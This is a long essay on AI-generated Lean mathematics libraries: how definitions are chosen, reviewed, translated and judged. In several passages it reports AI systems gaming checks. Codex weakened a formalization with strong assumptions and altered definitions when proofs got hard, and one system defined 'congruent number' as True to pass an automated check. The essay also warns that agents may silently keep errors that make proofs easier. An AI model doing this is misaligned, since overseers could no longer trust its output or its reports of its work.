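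Neither version is better for everyone. People who work with matrices would gain nothing from having to prove that each vector is in the domain of T†. So choosing a definition partly meant choosing whom to serve, and the people who wrote the roadmap may or may not have realised that they, or the agents, were making that choice.

### Why people might concentrate on plans

The best argument for Tau Ceti's arrangement is that people don't have time to do much more than plan. Spending one minute on each of its 366,101 declarations would take one person about three years of full-time work, and a Mathlib reviewer spends far more than a minute on a new definition. But a single roadmap or rubric can guide thousands of pull requests. If the agents keep making the same mistake, people can add a sentence to a rubric and affect every later review.

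The rubrics also partly provide the written standards that Marcello Paris asked Mathlib for. A newcomer can read them before writing anything and argue for changes, which is useful even if AI reviewers don't always apply them well.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes a less radical arrangement, in which AI does the mechanical parts of a review and people do the parts that need judgement. The paper is fairly positive about Tau Ceti's review cycle, but warns that mass formalization removes "trust by authority", the assurance that someone other than the author has checked the work.

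Tau Ceti's developers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope to earn trust by proving more theorems with those definitions and connecting them to other parts of mathematics, and they are working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions. These checks should catch many incorrect definitions but are less likely to expose overly narrow ones, because you could prove thousands of theorems about the Moore–Penrose inverse of a matrix without noticing that the definition fails for infinite sequences.

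What would happen without Tau Ceti also matters. AI companies are already formalizing mathematics on a huge scale, and the developers want a significant part of that work to happen in an open library under human direction. A public library with human-written plans looks much better when compared with private libraries that nobody outside the companies can inspect than when compared with Mathlib.

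Asher and Pellegrino's measurements give this view some support. They compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. Of the four, Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier had the most human-like proofs. The median definition in Tau Ceti has five theorems about it, compared with two in Mathlib, and other files use 42% of its declarations, compared with 29% in Mathlib. So Tau Ceti doesn't seem to share the problem with Gauss's sphere-packing code, where the AI produced definitions and then did nothing with them. But these figures don't show whether the definitions are the right ones.

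### Choices that the plan leaves open

The most serious objection is that a roadmap settles only a few of the choices that go into a library. The agents have to make the rest, and the people who wrote the roadmap may not know those choices exist.

This happened to Clason and colleagues. They wrote what they call a blueprint, an ordinary mathematical document based largely on Clason's lecture notes, and had Claude turn it into Lean. The blueprint introduced T† inside a theorem, as the extension of a certain linear map. A later theorem characterised T†y as the shortest of the best solutions, without repeating that T† is linear. Claude based its definition on the second description, as a function that returned the shortest best solution if there was one and 0 otherwise.

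Because of that junk value, the function is not linear on the whole space, just as Mathlib's functional calculus does not always respect addition. So every theorem that used linearity needed an extra assumption about the domain, and the agents had to prove the same facts repeatedly.

An AI reviewer had accepted this definition. Once the authors noticed the problem, they rewrote the blueprint to state in one place that T† is a linear map, what its domain is, and that it is undefined outside that domain. The new Lean definition followed that wording. Repairing the rest of the library took several hours of agent time.

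So people can control a definition through a plan, but only if the plan is specific about details that mathematicians usually leave to the reader. Clason and colleagues now also require agents to record why they chose one construction over the alternatives, and one of the authors approves or rejects the choice. By November they had personally reviewed all 22 of AutoIP's definitions that construct a new object. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) reports even more human control. Its authors chose the definitions and conventions, while agents wrote all the Lean code. Each project covers a single subject that its authors know well. Tau Ceti would need many more experts to do the same.

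Some choices are too small for a roadmap to mention but still affect how easily other people can use a library. For example, an author can register a structure as an instance of a general concept, so that theorems about that concept apply to it automatically. Asher and Pellegrino found that instances make up 10.7% of declarations in Mathlib but only 3.2% in Tau Ceti. Authors can also mark a declaration as private, so that no other file can use it. In Mathlib, 1.1% of declarations are private, compared with 14% (roughly 51,000) in Tau Ceti.

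Hiding a minor lemma can be good practice, so not all of these are mistakes. AI authorship also may not be the cause of the differences, since Tau Ceti is younger than Mathlib and covers different subjects. But Mathlib's collection of one-off proofs, which people wrote for a different purpose, resembles the rest of Mathlib on both measures. The differences suggest that Tau Ceti's agents have not yet learned all of Mathlib's practices, even with rubrics for reuse and interface design.

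### Formal Frontier

Formal Frontier's agents start from an existing text, so the text's author has already chosen the informal definitions. The Mathlib Initiative launched the project to make autoformalization useful to researchers while keeping the work open source, according to Backlist's *Formal Frontier*, an entry on a news aggregator. By November the project had 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers, with about 713,000 lines. Many build on one another. When Asher and Pellegrino tried to compile them, ten libraries were incomplete, though only 32 of the 3,273 files were missing.

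A textbook gives agents more detail than a short roadmap, but it doesn't remove the problem Clason and colleagues ran into, since their blueprint was already close to a textbook. Two books may also define the same concept differently, and someone has to decide whether their libraries should share a definition. Other files use 22% of the declarations in Formal Frontier, about half the share in Tau Ceti. The lower share isn't surprising for a collection that follows separate texts.

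*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how agents can convert a textbook into Lean by preparing the text, planning the formalization, and writing and reviewing the code. When an agent reports that it has finished a theorem, a compulsory review compares the result with the textbook, the plan and the history of the code. Human experts still had to step in where the text was ambiguous or a decision required a view of the whole library, as many choices of definition do.

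### Deferring to Mathlib

Tau Ceti's main protection against poor design is its rule of always deferring to Mathlib's design decisions. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib that Tau Ceti can adopt, and agents repair whatever the update breaks. If Mathlib adds its own version of something Tau Ceti already has, a "mathlib-overlap" label marks the work of switching to Mathlib's version.

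The developers have promised not to push anything from Tau Ceti into Mathlib, although Mathlib's contributors may take and adapt whatever they like. The promise keeps thousands of AI-written pull requests out of Mathlib's queue and lets its maintainers choose their own definitions when they reach a topic.

But the rule to defer to Mathlib doesn't help much when Mathlib has no definition to follow, and Tau Ceti exists mainly to cover such topics. The developers would answer that its agents can still follow Mathlib's general approach to design, but that approach sometimes supports two different choices. Returning 0 where T† has no value would match Mathlib's treatment of division, but Mathlib also has a type for linear maps defined only on part of a space. Clason and colleagues tried the first and switched to the second. An agent would need to understand why returning 0 is convenient for division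 and a nuisance for T†, which the rule doesn't explain.

The developers' broader reply is that they are not trying to produce the best definitions. They describe curation, clarity and understanding as "explicitly human activities" that belong in Mathlib and other libraries run by people. They want Tau Ceti only to be correct, formal and reusable, so they think it can cover a subject first without hindering those libraries.

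This limit on the project's ambitions is sensible, but it can't fully separate making a library reusable from curating it. To make a library reusable, someone has to decide how general each definition should be and which version other files should share, and those decisions are a large part of curation. Mathlib can choose differently later, but by then other projects may depend on Tau Ceti's version.

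### Who pays, and who gets there first

Contributors currently pay for the AI that writes their code. By default, an agent looking for new work picks a roadmap area at random, but whoever runs it can name an area instead. A company with a large computing budget could therefore fill in its favourite subject long before anyone else started on it, and its agents would make most of the small choices involved. Each round of work starts with maintenance and review, so a large contributor would also do a lot of useful upkeep.

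The developers want large contributors to pay for reviews as well. They could donate money or tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), or review pull requests with their in-house models. Individuals could then have their contributions reviewed for free, but an AI company might end up supplying both the model that wrote a definition and the model that approved it. Public rubrics make such a conflict of interest easier to detect, and the Apache licence lets anyone copy and change the result, but neither gives a mathematician without funding the means to build a rival version.

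The developers acknowledge that the cost of AI may exclude people and write that they are "not sure how to respond". They suggest campaigning for public and private funding or for limits on AI capabilities, and working on cheaper and open-weight models, but warn that any of these could have bad effects.

People without much money can still propose roadmaps, and may have the most influence that way. It would help them to know who decides on their proposals. Mathlib publishes a list of its maintainers, while Tau Ceti's GitHub page shows no public members. That may only be GitHub's default setting, but a project that relies on human direction should make it easy to find out who directs it.

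Tau Ceti also has rules to protect people who are already working on a subject. If someone registers a credible plan to formalize recent research, the developers will keep the relevant results out of the roadmaps. They won't wait for anyone to formalize foundational material, which they define roughly as what graduate students at a specialist conference would know.

Students get more protection. If it matters to a student or their supervisor that no other formalization exists, the developers will try to accommodate them, even by deleting material from the roadmaps, pull requests or the library itself. There are limits. A student could not reserve the whole of differential geometry, for example. The rule would have helped the undergraduate whose thesis topic Gauss completed in the sphere-packing project. It works best if the student registers early, because deleting a definition becomes harder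 once other files use it, and people who have already copied the code can keep it.

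## The views that AI can choose now and revise later, or that many definitions can coexist

Tau Ceti's agents may write a definition that nobody reads, but people approve a plan for the subject first. Other proposals don't require that approval. Some people want AI to build one library of all known mathematics as soon as possible and to fix bad definitions when they cause trouble. Others want to keep separately written projects in one place and let each project use its own definitions. The two approaches conflict over whether a concept should have one definition or several, although Justin Asher, who wrote "Formalize everything, now!", has worked toward both.

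### Paying for the foundations once

Asher argues for speed mainly because of the amount of work involved. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a branch of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. A Lean version that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, and the complete version took 1.2 million. Nearly all the code was therefore groundwork, and the next project that needs class field theory may have to write it again.

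According to Asher, projects repeatedly rebuild background mathematics in incompatible forms. This happened in the projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, unit distances and sphere packing, and most of the material they rebuilt never reaches Mathlib.

Asher therefore supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments would coordinate the work. Asher's version would produce one public library, independent of any single company, with "each concept defined once", each result proved once, and each formal statement linked to the informal one it represents. IFP's *The Infinity Project* similarly proposes a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to formalize all of mathematics within five years.

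Lean is not ready for a library of that size, as Asher acknowledges. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about five and a half hours to build on a machine with 96 processor cores. Lichtman estimates that all known mathematics would fill 10 billion lines, about 770 times as many as that proof. If build times grew in proportion, the same machine would need nearly six months. Asher wants Lean's developers to add distributed builds, shared caches, automated maintenance and better search. Search matters because today's models have to look up whatever the library contains.

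The duplicated work is a good argument for sharing foundations. Avigad and colleagues also want a large, coordinated effort, but they object to doing it as quickly as possible. Sharing also makes a bad definition more harmful, because it affects everyone who uses the library instead of one project's team.

### Picking the one definition

Even if each concept should have only one definition, someone still has to choose it. In February 2026, in the *sloplib* thread, Buzzard described trying to define a connected reductive group, a kind of symmetry group central to modern number theory. He first had to decide whether the basic object should be a scheme or a Hopf algebra, an algebraic structure that carries the same information. He then asked the mathematician Brian Conrad how to define "reductive", and the answer depended on another concept, "unipotent".

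Roughly speaking, a group of matrices is unipotent if you can choose coordinates in which every matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s below it. Conrad listed four equivalent ways to define this, and variants of two of them:

- The group is a subgroup of the matrices with that triangular shape.
- Every way of representing the group by matrices has that shape in suitable coordinates.
- You can build the group in stages from certain very simple groups.
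- Each element of the group is unipotent by itself. (This version is only for groups that are smooth, a technical condition.)

The third is the official definition in SGA 3, a standard reference from Grothendieck's circle, and the fourth is in Armand Borel's textbook. Conrad thought Borel's version might be more convenient to begin with, but pointed out that the general versions are useful even to people who study only smooth groups. Because the sources differ, an AI system told to follow the literature would still have to choose among their definitions.

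Conrad also warned Buzzard about a definition of "reductive" that is wrong over some fields. It works over the rational numbers, so an AI system could adopt it and prove many theorems before anyone noticed the problem.

Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude for a definition, and Claude left out the hard part. Asher tried a more elaborate setup, which produced a stronger condition than Buzzard wanted. He concluded that Claude needed "a bit more structure from us". Since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, there is little doubt that models can write definitions this difficult, but someone or something still has to choose between Borel's definition and Grothendieck's.

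### Letting an existing text choose

Axiom avoided many of these decisions by formalizing the Stacks Project, a text that mathematicians had already organised, so its AI agents did not have to decide what an algebraic stack is or which results should come before it. Johan de Jong started the project in 2005, and hundreds of people have contributed since. Each definition and theorem has a permanent four-character tag. Axiom had many agents working in parallel to translate the text, prove its theorems and fit the results together, then linked the Lean code to the tags.

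Some independent evidence supports using AI this way. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tested agents on software for numerical calculation. Results improved most when experts specified the representations and assumptions in advance. Without these specifications, agents sometimes changed the meaning of the original problem, added unsound assumptions or weakened the theorem. The study concludes that agents are effective at proofs once the formal architecture is fixed, but unreliable at designing it.

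A textbook determines only part of that architecture. Buzzard's group had trouble with isomorphic rings when it followed the Stacks Project. Axiom's agents could reuse the group's solution because their library builds on Mathlib. Where Mathlib had no solution, the agents had to find their own way to express what the textbook leaves to the reader.

Axiom's website for the library shows other decisions that did not come from the text. Several Lean declarations can share one tag, each covering a different part of it, so a person or an agent decided how to divide the original. Other tags are in red because Axiom judged that they did not apply to Lean.

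Axiom calls the result the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. Its size is easy to measure, but the claim that other people can reuse it comes from the company itself, and the library was only a month old in early December. The most useful evidence would come from outsiders who tried to prove a new theorem with it, including any who gave up.

The website describes the library more cautiously than the announcement does. It divides the library into `StacksCore`, which a person has checked against the text and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and `StacksFrontier`, which AI agents wrote and nobody has reviewed in that way. Axiom asks volunteers to review code in `StacksFrontier` and move it to `StacksCore`, and hopes that Mathlib will eventually take as much as is reasonable. People can therefore build on definitions in `StacksFrontier` before anyone has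 approved them.

The rules are stricter for new contributors, who must get a maintainer to approve the exact Lean statement they intend to prove before they formalize anything. Kenny Lau, one of the four maintainers, worked on Buzzard's first definition of a scheme as an undergraduate.

### Fixing definitions by building on them

The main argument for revising later is that mathematicians have always done so. In Buzzard's thread, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich reported a long discussion with the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who says "Math is robust." People get definitions wrong at first, and they find out when a theorem that should hold does not, or when the definition is too narrow. On this view, if AI gets the definition of a group wrong, it too will run into problems and have to change it.

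Kontorovich had already listed the steps people take when they formalize something: draft a definition, try interface lemmas, revise the definition, look for the right generality and tidy the code. He asked which of these steps AI could not eventually learn, and imagined separate agents for shortening proofs, extracting abstractions and moving results to the right file.

In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) want AI to formalize whole theories and then refactor the resulting code. They expect the refactoring to be valuable in itself, because structures that recur in different fields should be easier to recognise once those fields are all in formal code. People could then use the new abstractions to prove new results. By contrast, Mathlib reviewers usually ask for the right generality before they accept a definition.

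The history of Mathlib's definitions gives this view some support. Nelson's matroids and Buzzard's schemes improved because people built on an imperfect version and discovered what was wrong with it. But those people were willing to throw away work, and AI systems have sometimes responded to difficulties differently. In early 2026, Shreyas Srinivas asked Codex to formalize a famous theorem about the limits of distributed computing. The first definitions went smoothly. When the proofs became difficult, the model added very strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved them elsewhere or changed the definitions.

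Alex Meiburg predicted that such errors would compound. If an AI-maintained library accepted anything that compiled, some of its definitions would soon be nonsense. Other AI systems would build on them, and seeing bad examples would make these systems more likely to write bad definitions themselves. Meiburg thought large parts of mathematics could be "doomed", and that people would at least have to check that the definitions meant something.

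Markus de Medeiros had seen something similar in Iris-Lean, a project that is moving a library for verifying programs from Rocq to Lean. One person used AI to get well ahead of the main effort, in stages that each built on the last. Some of the early code looked reasonable, but the later code was full of huge proofs, and de Medeiros planned to redo the work instead of repairing it. This is one example from February, so it is weak evidence of what current models would do, but it shows how a library can get worse without any single step looking disastrous.

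The argument from robustness works less well for mistakes that make theorems easier, because an agent trying to finish a proof has no reason to report them. Even when agents notice a mistake, they may have already written millions of lines that depend on it. Supporters of speed reply that agents can rewrite those lines too, and that a rewrite that would have taken people years might now take days.

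Chris Birkbeck suggested a more modest use for fast AI, in a "mathlib beta" where people could try out definitions and then move the useful ones to Mathlib. This seems the most promising idea in the thread. Contributors proposed six definitions of a multigraph in early 2021, but nobody had time to prove the same theorems with each one. AI agents could now do that in parallel, and the rejected versions would be easy to delete because nobody would depend on them.

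Birkbeck also worried that if an AI-written library already contained a result, people might not bother to produce a better version for Mathlib, especially if they would get no credit for it.

### An archive of separate projects

Lean Pool does not try to settle on one definition. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created it at a University of Washington hackathon, and AI agents maintain it. According to its README, *lean-pool*, it is not a unified library, and most of its projects are independent of each other. Ilin wants it to become a formal counterpart to arXiv, where mathematicians post new papers.

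As Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, explains, agents search for suitable projects and import them, and people can also submit their own. The rules for admission are:

- The project must be a serious, complete formalization of a named, known result.
- It must not contain `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof.
- It may use only Lean's three standard axioms.
- It must have an Apache or MIT licence, both of which allow other people to modify and share the code.
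- It must come with a card that identifies its authors and source, says whether people or AI wrote the proofs, and explains the main results in ordinary language.

Automatic checks and an AI review look for violations, and maintainers oversee merges. On September 21, 2026, Lean Pool had 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines of code. According to the cards, people wrote the proofs in 70 projects, AI wrote them in 102, and the other 39 were mixed.

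Projects in Lean Pool may define the same concept differently or cover the same theorem. The library has two entries on Euler's pentagonal number theorem. Its AI reviewers have sometimes flagged duplicate definitions, but no general rule requires projects to share them. The main limit on repetition is that Lean Pool asks contributors not to copy in projects that are already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti, and to import Tau Ceti's files directly.

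Under this arrangement, authors don't have to agree on definitions. Nelson could keep vertex sets and Gouëzel could keep fixed vertex types, as authors in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs already can. Lean Pool also keeps all its projects compatible with the same version of Lean and Mathlib, so a user can at least import two of them together. That makes it more useful than 211 abandoned repositories that each work only with the version their author used.

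Bryan Wang argued similarly in Buzzard's thread that people are going to write Lean code with AI anyway, so it is better to collect it in one place than to let separate repositories drift apart. Srinivas replied that a central library is useful only if someone reviews the code and makes its parts work together. Ruben Van de Velde added that Mathlib's advantage is having one version of the real numbers or of a group, which putting everything in the same place doesn't guarantee.

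Some evidence suggests that people can reuse work from Lean Pool. One of its projects proves a theorem about subgroups using another project's results on graphs, and a third uses an existing library on entropy. Ilin also cites an audit of AI solutions to research-level problems, in which more solutions contained code matching Lean Pool's than code matching any other outside repository compared. But the audit counted copied code, and each copy creates another duplicate. Ilin is an interested party, and says that AI wrote almost all of the paper after its first page.

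### Accepting whatever Lean accepts

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two long-standing Mathlib maintainers, drafted a more permissive plan called "merely true" in late 2025 but had not launched it by February 2026. The blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* reproduces the plan in full. Under the plan, a repository would accept AI-written mathematics without human review, and a bot would merge any contribution that compiled without errors, `sorry` or new axioms.

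People would approve accounts instead of code. Each account would need an identifiable owner, such as a person, laboratory or company. Any approved contributor could modify or delete anyone else's work, and edit wars would lead to longer and longer suspensions. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and announce which files they had deleted, hoping that somebody's agents would repair and restore them.

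Floris van Doorn called this last rule the "most genius" part of the plan because it would remove fragile AI-written proofs, and the deleted files would give developers a good test for repair tools. The blog post expresses more doubt, because large parts of the library might regularly vanish. It suggests replacing broken proofs with `sorry` and having AI fill them in again.

The lack of review is easier to defend for proofs than for definitions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose developers relied on automatic checks. They first required only that a file compile, and all five files in the first run were empty. They then required at least one substantive declaration, and the system defined a congruent number with the single word `True`, which makes every number congruent. The correct definition is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers.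 For example, 6 is congruent because of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, but 1 is not.

The developers then found three more kinds of failure, each of which passed the check added for the previous one. In the last case, the definitions were faithful but half the theorem was missing. The checks in "merely true" would reject a file containing `sorry` but accept the bad definition of a congruent number, so the library could then contain a checked theorem that 1 is congruent.

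Terence Tao offered the Equational Theories Project as an example of useful mass-produced mathematics. The project determined which of more than 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22 million cases. It formalized about 600,000 of these in Lean, and the rest follow from them. Computers found nearly all the proofs, and few give any insight. This is a strong example for proofs, but all the cases concern a list of laws that people had chosen in advance. Martin Dvořák wanted to restrict an AI-written library similarly, by allowing new theorems about Mathlib's definitions but no new public definitions. Jireh Loreaux replied, "You can't get too far with that". Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state much of modern mathematics, which was why Buzzard had raised the subject.

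### Settling edits with scores or votes

If anyone may change anything, contributors need some way to settle disagreements. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* suggests giving the whole library a score and merging only those changes that improve it. One possible formula, where a lower total is better, is

log(length) + log(style violations) + log(sum of squared proof lengths) + log(compile time).

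The sum of squares penalises a few very long proofs more heavily than many short ones. Nobody could start an edit war, because undoing an improvement would make the score worse.

As written, the formula counts only penalties, so the easiest way to improve a library's score is to delete theorems. Replacing a difficult definition with `True` would often help too, by shortening the proofs that depend on it. A library with no style violations would score minus infinity, the best possible, whatever else was in it. The post presents the formula only as a starting point. Its author expects the best-scoring library to look strange and would adjust the formula over time, but then people would have to argue about the formula.

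Users also want different things. The post therefore considers letting each user supply a formula and adding up the results, or letting contributors vote. It asks how the paradoxes of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, might appear. Suppose that three contributors rank three definitions of a graph, one with a vertex type, one with a vertex set, and one with Nelson's numbers inc(v, e):

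| Contributor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vertex type | Vertex set | Numbers |
| B | Vertex set | Numbers | Vertex type |
| C | Numbers | Vertex type | Vertex set |

A and C prefer the vertex type to the vertex set, A and B prefer the vertex set to the numbers, and B and C prefer the numbers to the vertex type. Whichever definition the library has, two of the three would vote to replace it, so they could keep cycling through the same three definitions forever. Each replacement would force somebody to rewrite the theorems about graphs.

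Adding up scores avoids the circle, but whoever uses the largest numbers has the most influence unless somebody sets limits. With both methods, someone also has to decide who may take part, as the post recognises. In a library where one company can run thousands of agents, it matters a lot whether votes belong to people, accounts or contributions.

The post's last suggestion is to give different users different branches of the library and have AI carry changes between them. People could then use the definitions they prefer without winning a vote, but the AI would have to translate between definitions.

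### What translation costs

The main objection to letting definitions coexist is that people will not be able to combine the results. The usual reply is that someone can prove the definitions equivalent. Sometimes this is easy. Here is a second definition of an even number, with a proof that it agrees with the earlier one:

```lean
def HasEvenRemainder (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 2 = 0

theorem isEven_iff (n : ℕ) : IsEven n ↔ HasEvenRemainder n := by
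  constructor
  · rintro ⟨k, rfl⟩
    unfold HasEvenRemainder
    omega
  · intro h
    unfold HasEvenRemainder at h
    exact ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩
```

The new definition is "n leaves remainder 0 when you divide it by 2." The theorem `isEven_iff` works in both directions, so anyone can now use it to translate the earlier theorem about sums:

```lean
theorem evenRemainder_add (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : HasEvenRemainder m) (hn : HasEvenRemainder n) :
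    HasEvenRemainder (m + n) :=
  (isEven_iff _).mp
    (even_add_even m n ((isEven_iff m).mpr hm) ((isEven_iff n).mpr hn))
```

This proof converts both assumptions to the old definition, applies the old theorem, and converts the conclusion back. It uses `isEven_iff` three times and contains no new mathematics. AI can write thousands of proofs like this with little effort, but each adds to the library's length and compile time, and users still have to find the version they need.

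Translation is harder when two projects define their own types of object. Arthur Paulino pointed out in Buzzard's thread that two separate definitions of the natural numbers will never match in Lean, even if they work identically. Suppose one project uses ℕ and another uses its own type N. To transfer the theorem that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, you need a function f from N to ℕ that pairs up their members, and proofs that f respects the number 1 and the meanings of "greater than", "divides" and "prime". Later theorems about the same concepts can reuse these lemmas, but each new concept needs another.

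The number of translations also grows with the number of definitions. Directly connecting every pair of Conrad's six versions of "unipotent" would take 15 equivalences. Using one version as a hub would take only five, but somebody would have to choose the hub, and authors would then have a good reason to use that version from the start.

Someone also has to notice that two definitions are equivalent. Min and colleagues explain why this is difficult for software. Lean can check immediately that m + 0 is m, but showing that 0 + m is m takes a proof by induction. A program allowed to use any proof would treat all true statements as equivalent, including 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. When one checker with strict limits on its methods judged two statements equivalent, it was right 98% of the time, but it recognised only 48% of the equivalent pairs. These figures are for statements of theorems,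 and definitions may be harder. Min and colleagues also think equivalence is partly subjective, because it depends on how much calculation a reader does without noticing.

Some rival definitions are not equivalent at all. Chow (2025) considers these more worrying because they can lead to subtle errors, and gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies. One convention measures frequency in cycles and another in radians, and there are 2π radians in a cycle. If F is the transform of f in cycles and G is the transform in radians, then

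∫ |F|² = ∫ |f|², but ∫ |G|² = 2π ∫ |f|².

A library can contain both definitions of the Fourier transform, F and G, with a lemma that G(ω) = F(ω/2π). Lean distinguishes them because they are different functions. But a person or an AI system that reads only "the Fourier transform" in an informal summary could easily pick the wrong one and be off by a factor of 2π.

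## Whether one definition can be shown to be better than another

If people could rank rival definitions objectively, it would matter much less who chose them. A library could accept the definition with the best score, whether it came from a professor or an AI agent. Philosophers were arguing about what makes a definition good before formal libraries existed.

Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and in 1950 he set out four requirements for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, and it should be exact, fruitful and simple. He called a concept fruitful if people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he thought fruitfulness came in degrees, and he treated simplicity as a way to choose between candidates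 that do equally well on the other requirements.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once also used for whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept is less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because cold-blooded animals with gills have far more in common with each other than with whales. So the requirements can conflict, and Carnap gave no rule for how much similarity to give up. Lean users also give up similarity for fruitfulness when they define 1/0 as 0. A proof assistant enforces only exactness, and every definition that compiles is exact.

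Imre Lakatos thought that mathematicians find good definitions by trying to prove things. His book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but fails for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, where 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

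One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner surface is separate from its outer one. You can then restrict the theorem to solids that do flatten out this way, which is a new concept drawn from the proof.

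Both responses change a definition to rescue a theorem, as Codex did when Srinivas's proofs about distributed computing became difficult. Lakatos distinguishes a change that explains why the proof works from one that just removes the counterexample, but the kernel accepts either.

### The Legendre symbol

The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, argues that some definitions really are better than others, and that mathematics itself can show it. The main example is the Legendre symbol, written (n/p), which is not a fraction. For a whole number n and an odd prime p,

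- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n;
- (n/p) = 1 if p does not divide n, but n leaves the same remainder as some square number when you divide by p;
- (n/p) = −1 otherwise.

For example, a square that is not a multiple of 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1.

Mathematicians use the symbol to state the law of quadratic reciprocity. Take two different odd primes p and q, and ask whether p leaves the same remainder as a square when you divide by q, then ask the same with p and q swapped. The two answers agree unless p and q both leave remainder 3 when you divide them by 4, in which case they are opposite. With the symbol, this becomes a single equation:

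(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, the left side is (−1)(1) = −1, and the right side is (−1)³ = −1.

The Legendre symbol looks like a trick, because it moves the separate cases out of the theorem and into the definition. Tappenden compares this to a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, based on the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn". The symbol did shorten proofs. Dirichlet used a slightly more general version to reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two, though a sceptic could still call that a convenience.

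Tappenden replies that later mathematics settled the matter. The symbol turned out to have properties that its definition does not suggest. For instance, (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p), so (6/7) = (2/7)(3/7) = (1)(−1) = −1, and 6 is not among the remainders 1, 2 and 4. Mathematicians then looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers. After nearly 200 years, counting from Euler, they reached Artin's reciprocity law, which covers all these cases and many other number systems. Its central function, the Artin symbol, reduces to the Legendre symbol in the setting of the original law.

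Anyone can invent a generalization of a given function, and most are of no interest. Tappenden thinks this generalization of the Legendre symbol matters because it explains why reciprocity holds and connects parts of mathematics that had seemed unrelated. So whether the symbol is natural is "a mathematical question" whose answer people can defend.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks definitions are only a matter of taste, but it would not have helped a reviewer in 1798, when Legendre introduced the symbol. The reviewer would have seen a shorter way to state one theorem. Other notations probably looked equally promising and led nowhere, and philosophers seldom write about those. Experts can sometimes tell in advance which ideas will be fruitful. Gauss suspected early on that reciprocity would lead to much more, and Tappenden calls his instinct "astonishingly accurate". But Gauss was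 one of the greatest mathematicians, and his guess was about a theorem rather than a definition.

Fruitfulness also depends on what people want to know. At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that you can divide evenly only by 1 and itself. There is another way to define it: p is prime if, whenever p divides a product, it divides one of the factors. For ordinary whole numbers greater than 1, the two definitions agree. But consider numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Here

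6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

You can't break 2 into smaller factors, so it satisfies the school definition. But 2 divides the product on the right without dividing either factor, so it fails the second definition.

Number theorists reserve the word "prime" for the second property and call the first "irreducible", because the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on the second. Tappenden accepts that this choice depends on context. Someone who works only with ordinary whole numbers has no reason to prefer the second property, and the school definition is easier to understand.

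### Counting symbols

A computer cannot wait 200 years to see whether a definition was fruitful, but it can count how much writing the definition saves. Suppose the same passage of L symbols appears u times in a set of proofs. Writing it out each time costs uL symbols. If you give it a one-symbol name, you pay L + 1 symbols once and then one symbol per use, or L + u + 1 in total. So the name saves space when

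(u − 1)L > u + 1.

A 10-symbol passage is worth naming if you use it twice, but a 2-symbol one is worth naming only if you use it four times. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) applies this rule to intermediate claims inside Lean proofs.

You can compare two definitions of the same concept in a similar way. For each one, add the length of the definition to the length of all the proofs that use it, and choose the smaller total. Here is an invented example. Definitions A and B both describe graphs. An ordinary lemma takes 2 symbols with A and 3 with B. A lemma about deleting a vertex takes 12 symbols with A and only 4 with B. Ignoring the length of the definitions themselves, the totals are:

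| Lemmas in the library | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary, 10 deletion | 80 + 120 = 200 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
| 40 ordinary, 5 deletion | 80 + 60 = 140 | 120 + 20 = 140 |
| 40 ordinary, 2 deletion | 80 + 24 = 104 | 120 + 8 = 128 |

B is better if the library has more than one deletion lemma for every eight ordinary ones. Otherwise A is better, or they tie. Only the work that people do with the definitions changes from row to row.

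The length of the definition matters most in a small library. If B takes 50 more symbols to define than A, then A is better in the first row, with a total of 200 against B's 210. But in a library ten times as large, with the same mix of lemmas, B is better, with a total of 1,650 against A's 2,000.

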